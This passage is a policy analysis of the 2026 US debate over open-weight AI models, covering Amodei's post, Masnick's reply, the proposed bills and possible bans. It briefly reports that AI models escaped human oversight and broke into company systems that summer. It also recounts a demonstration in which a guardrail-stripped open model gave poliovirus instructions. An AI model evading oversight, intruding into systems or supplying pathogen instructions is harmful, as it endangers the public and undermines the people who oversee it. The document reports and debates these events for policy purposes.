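Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He rejects two claims he attributes to them: that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders most. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" an important path to safety, though they did state without qualification that open models broaden defence. Amodei's counterexample on defence is biology, where an attack could take far less time to prepare than a vaccine.

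He admits that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an engineered epidemic would threaten China too. If China refused, the tests would bind American developers of open-weight models while Moonshot and Alibaba went on publishing theirs.

### Techdirt's criticism

Two days later, Techdirt's founder replied in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). He argued that Anthropic opposed a ban but wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. If tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, he argued, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and holds back cheaper competitors.

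That doesn't quite follow, because Amodei offered the crackdown mainly as a response to his first fear, and a safety test would do nothing about a model that the Chinese army had trained in secret. Masnick would have had a stronger argument if he had questioned how much distillation helps China's army. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of American ones, but he gives no figures for how much of their progress comes from it.

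Masnick also finds it hypocritical for an industry that trained its models on whatever text it could get to call distillation "theft". Anthropic had paid authors a large settlement over pirated books. He regards both training on people's writing and training on another model's outputs as learning, so his position is consistent. Anthropic could answer that it sells its model's outputs under terms that forbid this use, whereas most authors never had a contract with an AI company. But that would make distillation a breach of contract, which is very different from theft and an odd basis for sanctions.

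He accepts that safety testing is important and that Anthropic's proposal would cover Claude too, but he worries that legally required testing will become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. Anthropic's exemption for less capable models protects most startups and universities from this, but it leaves out the sort of rival a closed lab has most to fear, a small company that builds a very capable open model.

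Masnick argues that openness has historically got security flaws fixed faster, so the burden is on Amodei to show that AI differs. This is his least convincing argument, because that history concerns software that defenders could repair. Amodei's example was a virus, and Masnick dismisses it as fear-mongering without saying how anyone would patch it.

When the government's export order took Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic protested that other models had the same ability. The Next Web argues that restricting one kind of capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules, and that Anthropic made this case in June, as the signatories did in July. Anthropic can reply that it objected to a sudden order against one company and now proposes tests for all. But its protest relied on the ability being available elsewhere, and a Chinese lab's rivals can make the same argument.

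### Who gains from open weights

Nvidia has an obvious interest in openness because, according to The State of AI, thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than five big providers would. Nvidia would also lose sales under Amodei's proposal on chip exports, which the letter does not discuss. Microsoft rents out computing power for both open and closed models. Replit and Perplexity build products on models that other companies train, and cheaper models lower their costs.

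Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have commercial interests, although The State of AI treats them as having none. Technology companies pay for much of the Linux Foundation's work, and most of Mozilla's income comes from a search deal with Google. But Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have a much longer record on openness than Nvidia, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction than Nvidia's.

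Closed labs have the opposite interest. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-model developers, mostly Chinese, then distil and turn into a cheap commodity. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign it knew of against its models. Critics including Trump adviser David Sacks warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant to serve the public end up protecting the largest firms.

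Later, in October, *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. Hashim's complaint that the rules were too light contrasts with Masnick's earlier fear of rules so heavy that only Anthropic could bear them. Both suspicions fit a company that prefers rules that cost it little, but on this evidence Anthropic was not simply trying to regulate its rivals out of business.

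These interests make both the letter and Amodei's post poor evidence of what independent experts believe, but they don't settle whether open weights should be legal.

### A different alliance from the 1990s

Programmers had corporate allies in the crypto wars too. RSA Data Security printed posters against the Clipper chip, and software firms such as Netscape and Microsoft lobbied against export limits that were losing them foreign customers. But cryptographers supplied the arguments, and hardly any of them sided with the government. Police and intelligence agencies were the main groups asking for limits.

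In 2026 the companies speak first and the experts are split. On July 28, four days after the letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself had signed the letter for openness a few days before Pachocki signed this one. The two requests are compatible, since one concerns who may have a model and the other how fast labs build the next. In 1993, by contrast, few cryptographers were asking for ways to slow the development of cryptography.

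Some heirs of the old digital-rights movement also want binding rules. On September 16 a coalition of safety, consumer and civic groups wrote to the Senate to ask for mandatory government standards with independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. Demand Progress Action signed the letter. Aaron Swartz, the programmer who wrote a manifesto for free access to scholarly papers, helped found that group's parent organization. The letter doesn't mention open weights, so its signatories may well support both openness and regulation.

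Policy institutes have meanwhile adopted the old slogans. The Atlantic Council's article against a ban on Chinese models has a heading, "Regulate conduct, not code," that would fit in Stallman's writing. Brookings published a piece calling policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. That argument, unlike Stallman's, would lose its force if open weights stopped serving national advantage.

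### What a ban could look like

A general ban was still hypothetical in November. That month, Meyers and two co-authors (2026) asked in the Lawfare article *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like, whether anyone could carry it out, and how it would affect countries' control over their own technology.

Officials and commentators had by then suggested several forms of action against Chinese models. Just Security lists a national emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings with the models, a ban on using them in government systems, disclosure requirements, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and informal pressure, such as calling executives before hostile congressional committees.

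A ban on government use is the easiest to justify and enforce, because the government would be choosing its own software. Disclosure rules are also modest, since a company that builds its product on Qwen would have to tell its customers, who could then decide whether they minded.

The emergency declaration is the most drastic form and has a legal weakness. It would rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress has amended to exempt "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok. Nobody knows whether a court would apply it to model weights. If a court did, it would accept the hackers' claim that weights are information under a trade statute, without having to decide whether weights are speech.

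Enforcement would depend on companies. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". For a ban on use, the likely chokepoints are the sites that distribute weights, the cloud services that run the largest models, and businesses with lawyers. A criminal with a copy on a private machine would ignore a ban that a bank would obey. Similarly, Netscape followed the encryption rules while cryptographers ignored them. This uneven compliance is a serious objection to a ban meant to stop attacks, but a weak one to a ban meant to keep American industry from relying on Chinese suppliers, since that ban would be aimed at users like banks and factories.

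A ban would also strengthen other countries' independence in some ways and weaken it in others. A government in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But Sharma compares China's approach, giving the weights away and then selling everything around them, to the strategy that made foreign telephone networks depend on Huawei. The comparison fits updates and cloud services better than a model already on the customer's own machines.

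Lawfare reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, which could end the supply from China. The article opposed an outright American ban, partly because Hugging Face's defenders had used a Chinese model during their own emergency. If China stopped publishing, the campaign for open weights in the United States would depend on American developers releasing better open models. For that reason, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority.

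### The bills in Congress

The three main bills before Congress target the most advanced models in general, and each would apply to open-weight models through its rules on testing and release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

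| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Republican backer | None | None | Maloy |
| Status on December 4 | Not passed | Not passed | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
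| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Federal safety standards |

A regulator can correct a mistake after a hosted model's release by ordering the company to switch the model off. Only the check before release is effective for open weights, so any of the three bills would probably make officials more cautious about them, even if its text treated hosted and open models alike. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but such orders would come too late for weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

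The MONITOR Act is the most direct threat to open weights because it would require developers to get permission before publishing them. The Ninth Circuit panel's objection to open-ended licensing in *Bernstein* also applies to it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. That would be a sensible compromise, because firm deadlines and a right of appeal to a court would place little burden on the public and would help developers whether or not a court ever called weights speech.

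The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For open weights, this revives the SB 1047 dispute over whether the original developer is responsible if a stranger retrains a model and the altered version breaks into a hospital's computers. Companies liable for every altered copy would probably stop publishing capable weights, but if they were never liable, they would have little reason to make refusals hard to remove.

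Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. It gave him instructions, though the demonstration doesn't show that they would work. An article in Tech Policy Press addresses the objection that safety reviews of open models are pointless if anyone can strip the guardrails within minutes. According to the article, people can also strip protections from closed models by retraining them, and this is no reason to leave the protections out. That argument justifies building guardrails, but not testing an open model only with its guardrails on, because attackers won't use that version.

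None of the bills would apply to a lab in Beijing unless the lab releases its model in the United States or an American company hosts the model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, they will match December 2026's best closed models on those tasks about a year before the main rules apply.

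None of the bills is law, and any that this Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, and they would still need President Trump's signature. The FRONTIER Act shows how much a bill can change. When Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July, it was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not among its sponsors.

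### The Columbia Convening

Some supporters of openness have tried to make open models safer instead of arguing over whether to allow them. In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought researchers, engineers and policy specialists together in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. More than 45 people took part in the meeting and the six weeks of preparation. Their proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), propose a research agenda with five priorities:

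- Involve the communities that AI harms most in deciding what counts as safe.
- Build content filters that will keep working as models change.
- Develop shared safety tools that any developer can use.
- Design stronger safeguards for AI agents, which act as well as answer.
- Widen the lists of harms that developers test for, especially in languages other than English.

The participants also mapped the stages of building and running an open model and noted which tools were available or missing at each. Their idea is that safety need not come from one lab's refusals. A school could run an open model with a strict filter, a hospital could run the same model with a different filter, and outsiders could inspect both. Hartford wanted something similar when he argued for composability. This approach would also address some of the complaints about legitimacy, because the people who run a service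 would choose its limits and could explain them.

The proposals do much less to stop someone who wants no limits, since whoever runs the model can turn a filter off. Researchers are therefore studying how to keep dangerous skills out of the weights, as Moonshot partly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two approaches complement each other because filters suit harms that vary by setting, such as sexual content in a classroom, while removing knowledge suits the few dangerous skills that hardly anyone needs.

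### What the resistance plausibly changed

The resistance has most clearly affected the wording of rules. Legislators rewrote the shutdown duty in SB 1047 to address the complaint that nobody controls downloaded copies, which only open-source advocates had much reason to raise. After open-source groups lobbied for an exemption, the European Union's AI Act excused open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. In early 2024 a US Commerce Department agency took public comments on open weights, and that July it recommended monitoring them but not restricting them for now. When the Biden administration put export controls on some model weights in January 2025, it exempted published ones. The Trump administration abandoned those controls that May, but mainly as part of a wider retreat from Biden's rules on chip exports.

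The veto of SB 1047 is harder to credit to the resistance. Newsom heard from open-source developers, but also from OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capitalists and members of Congress, and the reason he gave would also support regulating small models. The resistance made a veto easier to defend, but Newsom had ample reason to listen to California's largest industry.

In July 2026 the letter's one quick, visible effect was to force the leading labs to take a position. Masnick thinks OpenAI and Google signed because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. Amodei wrote his post expressly to answer the letter and the accusations around it, and he publicly committed Anthropic to opposing a ban on open weights as a category. The letter probably also made a ban on Chinese models less attractive to the White House, but any of three other factors might have done so on its own: American companies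 already depended on those models, a ban would have been hard to enforce, and the administration was planning a summit with China's president for September.

The resistance has lost ground on testing. Anthropic, most of the sponsors in Congress and part of the digital-rights movement now want the government to examine powerful models before release. The July signatories had hoped to limit such examination to "real and demonstrated harms". Support for testing grew mainly because AI models caused such harms that summer by breaking into companies' systems, and because former employees of the labs came forward with warnings. Jacobs cites the break-ins in her case for the SAFE AI Act.
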